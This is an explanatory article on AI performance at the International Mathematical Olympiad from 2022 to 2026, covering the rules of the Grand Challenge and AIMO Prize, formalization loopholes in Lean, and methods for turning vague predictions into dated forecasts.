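# Automated olympiad mathematics: how hard it is, and how to forecast when it will be solved

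## The olympiad and what AI systems have scored on it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students. Seven countries took part in the first one, in Romania in 1959, and 117 took part in 2026. The contest was for years the best-known target in automated theorem proving, the field that builds programs to find mathematical proofs. Its problems are new every year and draw only on school mathematics, yet most of the gifted teenagers who sit the exam fail to solve most of them. Researchers and forecasters disagreed widely about how hard the contest was for a machine and when a machine would win a gold medal. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 and full marks in July 2026. Forecasters can now check the old judgments and learn from them before making similar forecasts.

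### How the contest works

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the exam takes place on two consecutive days. Each day, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. They work alone and may use pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. A country can send up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university.

A solution must include a complete proof, not just an answer. Contestants earn a whole number of points from 0 to 7 on each problem, for a maximum total of 42, and can get partial credit for incomplete solutions. The leaders of a student's team and coordinators from the host country's marking group assess the script separately, then meet to agree on a score. Both use a marking scheme that the jury, made up of all the team leaders, approved before the exam.

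The jury also picks the six problems from a shortlist of proposals that the participating countries send in. Proposals should not have appeared in any previous competition. The IMO describes the planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so problems 3 and 6, the last on each day's paper, are meant to be the hardest.

The score needed for a medal depends on how the contestants do that year. The rules normally limit medals to half of the contestants and split gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so gold goes to roughly the top twelfth. The gold threshold was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In 2026 it was 29 again, with 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One member of the British team won gold that year with 29 points, after solving four problems completely and scoring one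 point on problem 6 and none on problem 3.

### Proofs for people and proofs for machines

A small problem from the 1964 contest illustrates the two ways of writing a proof. The problem is to find all positive integers n for which 2ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 7.

A student might answer "the multiples of 3" and argue as follows. When divided by 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4 and 1, and then the cycle repeats, because 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1. So 2ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 7 exactly when 2ⁿ leaves remainder 1, which happens when n is a multiple of 3. This is a natural-language proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose that a person has to read and judge. The reader fills in the small steps, such as why the cycle goes on forever.

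A formal proof leaves the reader nothing to supply. Its author writes in a language with an exact grammar, and a computer program checks each line against the rules of logic. Most formal olympiad systems use Lean, a proof assistant, which means that it is both the language and the checker. In Lean the 1964 problem could look like this:

```
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem imo_1964_p1 :
    {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ 7 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1} = answer := sorry
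```

The word "sorry" marks a blank. The solver has to replace the first blank with the answer, here the set of positive multiples of 3, and the second with a proof that the answer is right. Problems that ask for both an answer and a proof are called determine problems. Other olympiad problems state the claim and ask only for a proof. Determine problems are common. Members of the Lean community (2025) noted on their forum that all five non-geometry problems of the 2025 contest were of this type. Developers call a test formal-to-formal when the system receives a problem in a formal language and has to return a formal proof.

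Formal proofs can be very long. Axiom (2026), the startup behind the Lean system AxiomProver, described a solution to a problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. The solution looks obvious in prose, but the Lean version ran to 2,054 lines and took the system 518 minutes. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that another problem from the same contest took 110 minutes, 652 lines and about 7 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

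Lean checks the proof automatically, so nobody has to referee it. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem on the exam paper, because Lean cannot check this. *Magenta* (2026), a system that writes an informal solution and then a Lean version of it, used a final judge on the IMO 2026 problems to compare the original problem and the informal argument with the Lean file. If the judge finds a mismatch, or a step missing from the Lean version, the solution does not count as complete, even though Lean has accepted it. A former IMO medalist was also asked to mark the solutions independently.

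### From two adapted problems to gold, 2022 to 2025

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a neural theorem prover for Lean that had solved two problems adapted from the IMO. Most of the other problems OpenAI showed came from easier American school contests. Nobody had tested the program on a complete IMO paper, so it has no score out of 42. The result is still a useful starting point because it shows what counted as news in this field three and a half years before an AI system reached a gold-medal score.

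In July 2024, Google DeepMind attempted a full IMO paper using AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles geometry. Together the systems solved four of the six problems completely and scored zero on the other two, for a total of 28 points, one short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the IMO's rules. However, people first translated the problems into formal language by hand, as the programmer Simon Willison recalled a year later, and the systems took between minutes and three days per problem, while students have nine hours for all six.

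A year later, AI systems were tested without those two departures from exam conditions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved five of the six 2025 problems in natural language under contest time limits, for 35 points, and that former IMO medalists, rather than the IMO itself, graded the proofs. An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini, running in Deep Think mode, also scored 35 points. IMO coordinators graded its proofs, and Dawn reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result. Neither company gave its model tools or internet access.

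The two models solved the same five problems, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out, and both missed problem 6. Each scored 35 points, which was the gold threshold, so losing one more point would have meant silver. Five students got full marks that year.

Google DeepMind prepared its model for the 2025 IMO by giving it more thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a commentary from the time. The commentary's author considered this far less specialized help than a human contestant gets in training, which seems fair.

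A mark from the IMO's coordinators is good evidence that a proof is correct, but no evidence of how the company obtained it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported Dolinar's 2025 statement that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, the amount of computing they used or the absence of human help.

Systems that write Lean also took part in 2025. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four problems and part of a fifth in three days. The IMO gave it 30 points, enough for silver, and it completed the fifth problem after the contest. The startup Harmonic also published Lean proofs of five problems, produced by its system Aristotle. None of these systems solved Problem 6. It is a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, as are the two that Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve in 2024.

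Publicly available models were much weaker at the time. MathArena, a project that tests language models on fresh contest problems, tested them on the 2025 olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. With four attempts at each problem and the best one selected, it solved one problem and earned substantial partial credit on two more, according to Epoch AI. It scored about 13 points, below the 19 needed for bronze. xAI's Grok 4 scored 5 out of 42. Someone who followed only public models in the summer of 2025 would have placed the state of the art well below a medal, just as two unreleased models reached gold.

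### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai, with exams on July 15 and 16. The MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) reports a record 666 contestants. Seven had perfect scores.

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores within days: Huawei for its AI system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, for its model dots-note-3.0. According to an AFP report in The Standard, the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit solutions within a set time, and sent them to the IMO's organizers for grading. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that no large language model had previously earned a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0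 was the lightest of a family of three models and still in beta, and that the company planned to release it openly.

AxiomProver produced Lean-checked solutions to all six problems. Axiom Math also published its Lean versions of the problem statements, so others could run the same test. One group used them to test an open-source agent it had built, which lets language models solve, review and verify over many sessions. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that this agent also solved all six problems, under a rule that gives no partial credit. The system NVIDIA submitted to the 2026 competition works wholly in natural language, without a formal prover or any other tool. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes it and comes with the trained models, training data and code.

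The larger change from 2025 was in models that anyone could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, describes a test in which the model had no tools or supporting software. The model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, with a limit of 256,000 tokens per solution. Three other AI models judged the solutions against marking schemes that a model had drafted and the testers had compared with public solutions. A solution counted only if all three judges accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which the testers had chosen in advance so that nobody could pick the best, and gave each 7 out of 7. The human marks are an important check because two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models. Since all 24 solutions were accepted, luck is unlikely to explain much of the result.

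A model tested after the exam may have access to the solutions, which spread quickly. Evan Chen (2026) had published his in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* by July 17. During the 2025 contest, a member of the Lean forum watched a chatbot's app search the web for the problem and its solution. A model cannot use published solutions if it has no internet access and its training data ends before the contest. Opus 5 met both conditions, with a knowledge cutoff in May 2026.

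Here is the record from 2022 to 2026. The figure in brackets is that year's gold threshold.

| Year | System | Result | Time used | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI's Lean prover | 2 adapted problems | no exam sitting | Lean |
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 (29) | minutes to three days per problem | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 35 (35) | contest time | former IMO medalists |
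| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 (35) | contest time | IMO |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 30 (35); later 5 of 6 problems | three days for the 30 points | IMO; Lean |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | 5 of 6 problems | – | Lean |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 (29) | within the organizers' limit | IMO |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 (29) | within the organizers' limit | IMO |
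| 2026 | AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | 6 of 6 problems | – | Lean |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 (29) | up to 256,000 tokens per solution | three AI models, human experts |

### What a gold medal costs

By the end of July 2026, some people were asking how cheaply a model could win gold, no longer whether one could. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the six problems and published the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Two AI models marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Prices are in US dollars.

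| Model | Points on problems 1–6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | 3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | 17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | 5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | 30 | 0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | 30 | 1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 21 | 2.39 |
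| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 16 | 0.23 |
| Median contestant | 7, 1, 0, 7, 2, 0 | 16 | |

The twelve-cent price of DeepSeek V4 Flash's gold medal covers only its best run. Cline made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem, whereas a student hands in one paper. Even under these generous rules, the model cleared the gold threshold by only one point, and it could easily have won silver in a single sitting. The threshold was also lower than the year before, when ByteDance's 30 points earned only silver. Still, the model had no special olympiad training, and Cline says it can run on a small local machine. Even a silver medal for a few dozen cents would take far fewer resources than Google DeepMind needed for one in 2024.

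Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model the task, keeps notes and decides when to try again. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) measured this on the same six problems. Its team ran five models through the provider's web interface, the provider's own coding agent, and AutoFyn, the team's own harness. A proof got 7 only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. An AI model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

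GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its provider's agent, close to the 21 that Cline found, and 32.0 in AutoFyn. By the 2026 thresholds, changing only the harness raised it from bronze to gold. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 gained nothing because it solved the whole exam in both harnesses. AutoFyn did not help the weaker models solve problem 3, which they failed in all eighteen attempts across the two harnesses.

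## Deciding what counts as solved

"AI solves olympiad mathematics" could mean several events with different dates, including the gold-medal scores of July 2025 and the full marks of July 2026. Two targets set in advance, one with a $5 million prize, may still be open. A forecaster therefore has to choose an event before estimating its date. An event's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether it has happened.

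Traders in a 2026 prediction market bet on whether "any AI gets a gold medal" at that year's IMO. According to the listing on Struct, they at one point paid 82 cents for a share that would pay a dollar if the answer was yes. But under the market's rules, the answer depended on two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and a gold-medal score alone satisfies neither project's rules. A trader who correctly predicted the full marks of July 2026 could therefore still lose money.

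### Two sets of rules

The IMO Grand Challenge, which the computer scientist Daniel Selsam and others started in 2019, called for an AI that could win gold in a formal-to-formal version of the contest, in which the system receives the problems and writes its proofs in Lean. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, had to be able to verify each one in ten minutes, about as long as the organizers thought a human judge needs for a student's solution. The system had the same time as the students and could use any amount of computing power, but it could not query the internet. Its developers had to release it as open source before the first day of the IMO, in a form that others could easily reproduce.

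There was also no partial credit, so each problem earned either 7 points or none. Four complete solutions give 28 points, one short of the gold threshold in both 2024 and 2026, so a machine would have needed five. Students can earn the missing point through partial credit on another problem. Judging by the scores the British Mathematical Olympiad published for its 2026 team, the rule would have moved one of the six students from gold to silver, one from silver to bronze, and one from bronze to no medal.

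The effect on AI systems is just as large. Six of the eight models that Cline tested on the 2026 problems reached the gold threshold. Without partial credit, only two would have: GPT-5.6 Sol with 42 points and Claude Fable 5 with 35. Kimi K3 would have dropped from 35 to 28. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which reached gold for twelve cents, would have dropped from 30 to 21, a bronze score.

XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the AIMO Prize in November 2023 with quite different rules. According to the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, models must receive the problems in the same format as the students and write human-readable solutions that an expert panel can grade by the usual olympiad criteria. The $5 million Grand Prize goes to the first model that performs at gold-medal standard in a competition the organizers have approved. Entrants must also follow a "public sharing protocol" before receiving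 the money. For the first of the smaller progress prizes, in 2024, this meant that teams had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

Both projects therefore call for a public release, but at different times. Releasing the system before the exam lets outsiders confirm that nobody adjusted it after seeing the problems. Releasing it later, before the prize money is paid, still makes it available to others but can't prove that it wasn't adjusted.

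When the prize appeared, Lean users discussed its gaps in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a forum thread that Renshaw (2023) started. One gap was solution length. The IMO has no page limit because nobody can write a thousand pages by hand in four and a half hours, but a computer can produce that many, and someone would have to read them. The Grand Challenge avoids this problem with its ten-minute check. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, worried in the same thread that a technology company might win gold and publish in *Nature*, yet the result would not count because it relied on proprietary parts. Other teams would then spend a year reproducing it in public. Renshaw replied that this sounded like a good outcome.

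### Whether the 2025 gold medals counted

Rute's scenario nearly happened. On July 21, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini model had worked in natural language from the official problem descriptions, within the 4.5-hour limit. This was closer to what students do than anything the Grand Challenge had proposed, but it broke the Grand Challenge's rules because the model was closed and did not use Lean.

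Members of the Lean forum argued about this the same day in *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread that Kunvar Thaman (2025) opened. One member suggested relaxing the rules, arguing that the point of requiring Lean was independent verification, which the IMO's own graders had now provided. Thaman objected that nobody can waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the Grand Challenge committee, disagreed that verification was the point. He wanted to promote proof assistants and open-source methods, and wrote that the challenge was "absolutely" meant to demand both.

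The disagreement is about why the rules required Lean. If Lean was only a way to get trustworthy marks, a panel of IMO coordinators is a fair substitute, but if the aim was to advance formal mathematics, no prose proof can meet it. The published rules supported both readings. They introduced the Lean version "to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules", which suggests the first purpose, but they did not mention the aim that Buzzard described. Thaman's objection is still the right principle for a forecast. Someone who bet on the written rules in 2024 should not lose because a committee found a different result impressive in 2025.

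The challenge's page describes the rules as a preliminary proposal, and Buzzard confirmed in August 2023 that the committee had done nothing in years.

### Four conditions for an honest test

Joseph Myers, who later marked Google DeepMind's 2024 solutions with Timothy Gowers, was not on the committee but gave the practical details more thought than any of its members. In January 2023 he proposed four conditions for entrants in *Current status?*, a forum thread that Lacker (2020) had started. Each condition was meant to prevent a particular way of getting a good score without deserving it.

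The problems have to be new, and entrants must finish coding and training before the IMO. Otherwise a system may have already read a solution to a problem it is given. The 2024 attempt shows that the condition on training needs careful wording. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof kept training during the contest, on variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself. This broke Myers's condition as worded but was consistent with its purpose, since the system was learning from its own proofs and not from anyone's solution.

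The marking criteria should be objective and public, so that outsiders can check a score, which guards against generous marking. The IMO's marking schemes are not public, and markers can disagree about whether a vague passage completes a proof. For a system that writes prose, Myers therefore wanted an independent assessment by someone who had coordinated that problem at the IMO. In 2026, two evaluators reported different scores for the same model. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tried the problems on four models and reported 42 points for each, including Kimi K3, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Cline gave Kimi K3 a score of 35. The cause could be the settings, the number of attempts or the marking, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

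Developers should declare publicly before the exam that they are taking part. Otherwise, they can announce good scores and withhold the rest. A forecaster who sees only the announced scores will overestimate how reliably these systems perform.

For formal systems, people should agree before the competition that the formal statements are accurate translations, so that a system doesn't get credit for solving an easier problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can change the meaning of a problem. A missing word can even make a problem trivial. In the thread *Suggested formalization conventions*, which Myers (2025) opened, Renshaw pointed out that the version of a 1971 problem on the IMO's website asks for a proof that a certain "finite set" exists, and the empty set trivially meets the requirement.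 Myers found a scan of the original exam paper, which has "non-empty".

In 2023, a prospective entrant, Yutaka Nagashima, planned to use a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and to translate the 2024 problems personally after the contest. Nagashima said this was because the difficulty of finding a proof can change dramatically with the wording of the formal statement. Myers advised publishing the translation conventions beforehand and committing to announce the result even if the program solved nothing, and Nagashima agreed to both. In 2025, Myers recommended that all entrants use one shared, independently written Lean version of each problem. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) added that entrants who reported Lean results without such a shared version would have "earned criticism" for evading comparison.

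### Why a formal problem may not force an answer

"Determine" problems caused the longest argument on the forum. Suppose the question is how many roots an equation has. A natural formal version would be "there exists a number n such that n is the number of roots". As the researcher Miroslav Olšák pointed out in Lacker's thread, a solver can validly prove this by choosing n to be "the number of roots", without working out what that number is.

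Giving the answer its own blank in Lean does not close the gap. In the 1964 problem, which asks when 7 divides 2ⁿ − 1, the expected answer is the set of positive multiples of 3. A solver could instead copy the question into the space for the answer:

```
def answer : Set ℕ := {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ 7 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1}

theorem imo_1964_p1 :
    {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ 7 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1} = answer := rfl
```

The word "rfl" tells Lean to check that the two sides are equal by definition. Here they are, so Lean accepts the file. A human marker would give it no marks, because the contestant has only repeated the question. The logic has no test for whether an answer is explicit enough. It doesn't distinguish "the multiples of 3" from "the numbers for which 7 divides 2ⁿ − 1", because they are the same set.

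Forum members proposed several fixes. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, suggested requiring that Lean be able to compute any numerical answer and print its digits in finite time, but saw that this would not cover problem 1 of 2023, which asks for all composite numbers whose divisors satisfy a certain condition. The expected answer is the prime powers with exponent at least 2, but a computer can test the original condition on any given number, so a solver could return the condition itself as a working program. Olšák suggested listing, for each problem, the operations that an answer may use. Myers preferred to have a person read the answer while Lean checks the proof. This takes little effort because the answer is usually one line long, and a person can accept different forms of the same answer. It seems the best of these solutions, though it means that a formal-to-formal contest still needs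 a human judge.

Myers had also suggested an "easy mode", in which the formal statement contains the answer and the system only has to prove it. Any claim of success would have to mention this. In "hard mode", the system has to find the answer first. Olšák saw little harm in providing the answer, arguing that the proof is the main part of any IMO problem. Buzzard disagreed, because it may be obvious that some number works, and all the effort may go into finding the right one. By November 2023, Buzzard thought it better to ask for solutions in natural language, because that made the question much easier to define. The committee never ruled on the matter.

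Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Discover and Prove*. They had experts rewrite two standard collections of formal problems in hard mode. In one of them, miniF2F, 194 of the 244 problems had an answer to find. The experts also corrected about 15 errors in that collection and 20 in the other. One error was in a 1962 IMO problem that asks for all real numbers satisfying an inequality. The old easy-mode version required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that every number in the range is a solution, so a system could get full credit for half the problem.

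The team then built a system in which a language model finds an answer in ordinary prose, checks its reasoning and writes the answer into the Lean statement. A separate prover then tries to complete the proof. Language models found the right answer to more than 80% of problems on which formal provers succeeded less than 10% of the time. This supports Olšák, at least for current models, because most attempts failed at the proof. But different kinds of system did the two tasks, and some of the gap must come from the weakness of the Lean provers, which were much smaller specialist models.

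### Whether AlphaProof was given the answers

The question became practical in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points. Three of the four problems they solved (1, 2 and 6) were determine problems, and the Lean theorems that the company published already contained the answers. For example, problem 6 asks for the smallest possible value of a constant, and its theorem includes the answer, 2. Some readers concluded that people had supplied the answers and that AlphaProof had been tested in easy mode.

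Google DeepMind's own account contradicts this. The 2024 announcement describes AlphaProof as "determining the answer and proving it was correct", and credits part of the team with work on "final answer determination", but doesn't explain how it was done. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the procedure sixteen months later. After experts had translated the problems into Lean, the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available language model, for hundreds of candidate answers, showing it some handwritten examples and letting it run Python code. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong candidates and then tried to prove the rest. The published theorems contain the right answers because they are the versions AlphaProof proved.

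Even specialists missed this. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread that Wieser (2025) started, a reader of the paper asked how the system could have guessed that (1, 1) was the only solution to problem 2. The reader found the passage about Gemini a day later.

The answers came from machines, but not from AlphaProof alone. A forecast should allow this kind of combination if it is about "an AI system", but not if it is about a single model. Finding the answers was also easier than proving them. Gemini guessed all four answers correctly, including the one for problem 5, which AlphaProof then failed to prove. That correct guess earned no points, since the total of 28 is exactly four complete solutions.

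The dispute made no difference to most forecasts. The score was a point below gold, and each of the three proofs took two to three days, so a question about gold under exam conditions would have resolved to "no" either way. The dispute did matter for a question about silver with no time limit, because if people had supplied the answers, the geometry problem would have been the only one the systems solved in the form the students saw.

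### What has happened, by definition

Each definition of "solved" gets its own date. For those that are still open or unclear, the table lists what is missing.

| Definition | First met | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score, marked by qualified people | July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model; former IMO medalists marked it |
| Gold-medal score under IMO grading | July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think; the IMO could not check computing power or human help |
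| Gold-level Lean proofs within the students' time | **Unclear** | Lean systems needed days in 2025; AxiomProver proved all six problems in 2026, but its total time is unclear |
| Gold-medal score by an openly released model | By July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the best of several attempts and AI markers; **unclear** under IMO grading |
| Full marks under IMO grading | July 2026 | Celia and dots-note-3.0, according to the two companies |
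| Full marks by a model anyone can use | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, with human experts as markers; **unclear** under IMO grading |
| IMO Grand Challenge, as written | **Apparently unmet** | No known system combines Lean, the time limit and a release before the first day; the committee is inactive |
| AIMO Grand Prize | **Apparently unclaimed** | No announcement of a winner found as of December 2026 |

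"A model anyone can use" is ambiguous. Anyone can pay to use Claude Opus 5, but nobody outside Anthropic can download it or see how it works, whereas NVIDIA's 2026 system is fully published. This difference matters to someone concerned with reproducible science, or with whether a government could restrict the technology, but not to someone who only wants to know when schools will have such a tool.

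The prize's status is the least certain entry. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) announces a July 2026 event in Japan where the prize's main organizer and several winners were due to speak. It lists winners of smaller awards but no Grand Prize winner. An open model could not win the Grand Prize just by scoring well on the IMO problems, because it has to compete in an event that the organizers have approved.

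Traders betting on the prize had to allow for these conditions. Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* would resolve "yes" only if XTX Markets announced a winner before 2026. At one point it stood at 52%, while a related question, on whether an AI would get bronze or silver at any IMO by the end of 2025, stood at 89%. Part of that gap reflects the higher score required for the prize, and part may reflect the requirements for a public model and an approved contest.

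### A checklist for the event

The following points cover the event half of a forecast. They apply to other contests and benchmarks as well as to the IMO.

- Name the exam, and require problems that nobody had published when the system's training ended. If the system may keep learning during the exam, state what it may learn from.
- Give the score as a number or as that year's official threshold, and say whether partial credit counts.
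- Name the markers. Decide in advance whether the developer's own marking is enough if nobody else marks the work.
- Specify what the system receives and what it must return. For formal problems, say who writes the translation, when others approve it, and whether it contains the answer.
- Set limits on time, computing power and outside tools. State how many attempts the system gets and who picks the one that counts.
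- Say whether several programs working together count as one system, and what people may do between receiving the problems and handing in the solutions.
- Choose between a private system, one that the public can pay to use, and one that the public can download. If a release is necessary, say whether it must come before the exam.
- Name the source that will settle the question, check that its rules match the headline, and name a substitute in case the organization stops work.
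- Apply the draft to results that are already known, such as AlphaProof's 28 points and Gemini's 35. If two careful readers disagree about whether one of them qualifies, rewrite the draft.

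## Turning "soon" into a dated forecast

After defining the event, a forecaster still has to say when it will happen and how likely that is. People who talk about AI and mathematics usually offer a vague phrase instead. At a dinner on November 19, 2026, a guest asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was still "several more years" away. The next day, Aaronson woke up to news of the proof and told the story in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

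### How differently people read vague words

The best-known evidence comes from American intelligence. In March 1951, analysts told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, far higher than the official had assumed. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) describes asking the other board members the same question. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%, so they had approved the sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was likely.

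Kent then tried to give the common phrases fixed meanings. A first list of eleven drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support, so Kent cut it to five and began with the numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues laughed at the chart, one complained of "bogus precision", and the scheme never caught on. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark described a CIA survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other phrases. Wark also noted that "few" and "several" are imprecise, so a forecast of "a few years" is imprecise too.

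The length of time a word like "soon" implies also depends on the event it describes. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, ran two experiments on how people interpret words such as "soon", "recent" and "just". In their example, "just" covers a much longer interval in "John has just married" than in "John has just smoked a cigarette". The interval seems to depend on how long an event lasts and how often it happens. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) builds a mathematical model on the idea that the word and the event jointly determine the meaning. Readers share a rough sense of how long cigarettes and weddings last and how often they happen, but nobody knows how often machines prove famous conjectures, so each reader has to guess what "soon" means in that case.

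Those guesses probably depend on what people are used to. *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* describes a British study in which people said whether they watched "a little" or "a lot" of television and then gave the hours. Social classes that watched more television gave higher numbers for the same words. The study was about quantities, not dates, but a similar gap could easily exist between an engineer who sees a new model every few months and a mathematician whose problem has been open for fifty years.

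One person's usage can also change over time. In November 2026 Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, recalled thinking that a record for fast matrix multiplication might stand "for a long time", which he said meant "perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI". He was joking, but a reader in 2020 would not have guessed that "a long time" meant a few weeks.

"Soon" has no deadline, so the speaker can always ask for more time. "Not on the horizon" describes only what the speaker can see now, so it remains true even if the event happens next month. Both statements can be honest, but no outcome can show them to be wrong, so neither the speaker nor the audience learns anything from the result.

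### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to find ambiguities in a question. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future event, but cannot read the speaker's mind, could answer it without asking what the speaker meant. "Will AI master olympiad mathematics soon?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "master" and "soon" mean. "Will the IMO's coordinators give an AI system at least 35 points on the 2025 problems by July 31, 2025?" nearly passes, though the clairvoyant might still ask whether two programs working together count as one system.

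A forecast needs a clear test as well as a date. In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem". The chess prediction was clear enough to be proved wrong, since no computer was anywhere near the title by 1968.

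The theorem prediction is harder to judge. In the 1960s a program called SAM, working interactively with mathematicians, helped solve an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. The clairvoyant could see every line of SAM's output and still not know whether the result was "important" or whether SAM, which worked with people, had discovered it. Most people would say the prediction failed, and they are probably right, but they are applying a standard that Simon and Newell never wrote down.

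Simon and Newell could have published a list of twenty open problems and predicted that a computer would solve at least one of them. This would have passed the test, but it would not have counted a wonderful proof of something that wasn't on the list. In most forecasts, a precise question can similarly miss what people care about, so it often helps to ask two or three that miss it in different ways.

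### Five steps from a remark to a forecast

Suppose someone says in January 2024 that AI will win gold at the IMO "in a few years". An interviewer can turn this into a forecast as follows.

1. **Name the event.** The interviewer asks which result would make the speaker say "that's it". Here it might be a gold-medal score on all six new problems, within the students' time.
2. **Ask for three dates.** By when would the speaker be 10% sure that it had happened, by when 50%, and by when 90%? An imaginary speaker might answer July 2024, July 2026 and July 2030. Some people have no 90% date, because they see more than a 10% chance that the event will never happen. They should say so.
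3. **Write the resolution criteria.** These cover the details of marking, attempts and outside help that decide borderline cases. Dates should be calendar dates. A commenter on Aaronson's blog recalled a bet that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis "by the end of next year", and an outsider cannot tell from this which year the bettors meant.
4. **Name a judge.** It should be a person or organization that will still be active on the last date and has no stake in the answer. The judge also needs a deadline, since checking a proof may take months.
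5. **Write down what would change the speaker's mind.** The imaginary speaker might say: "If no system solves three problems by July 2025, I will move my 50% date back by two years." Without such a statement, it is easy to explain away bad news when it arrives.

The three dates in the second step matter most. Many people give only one, and Gasarch's predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture show what this leaves out. The conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, was open until OpenAI released an AI proof in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch lists three predictions. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 Gasarch predicted a proof by 2046. Gasarch calls this last prediction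 "right literally but wrong really", because it was meant as 10 to 20 years.

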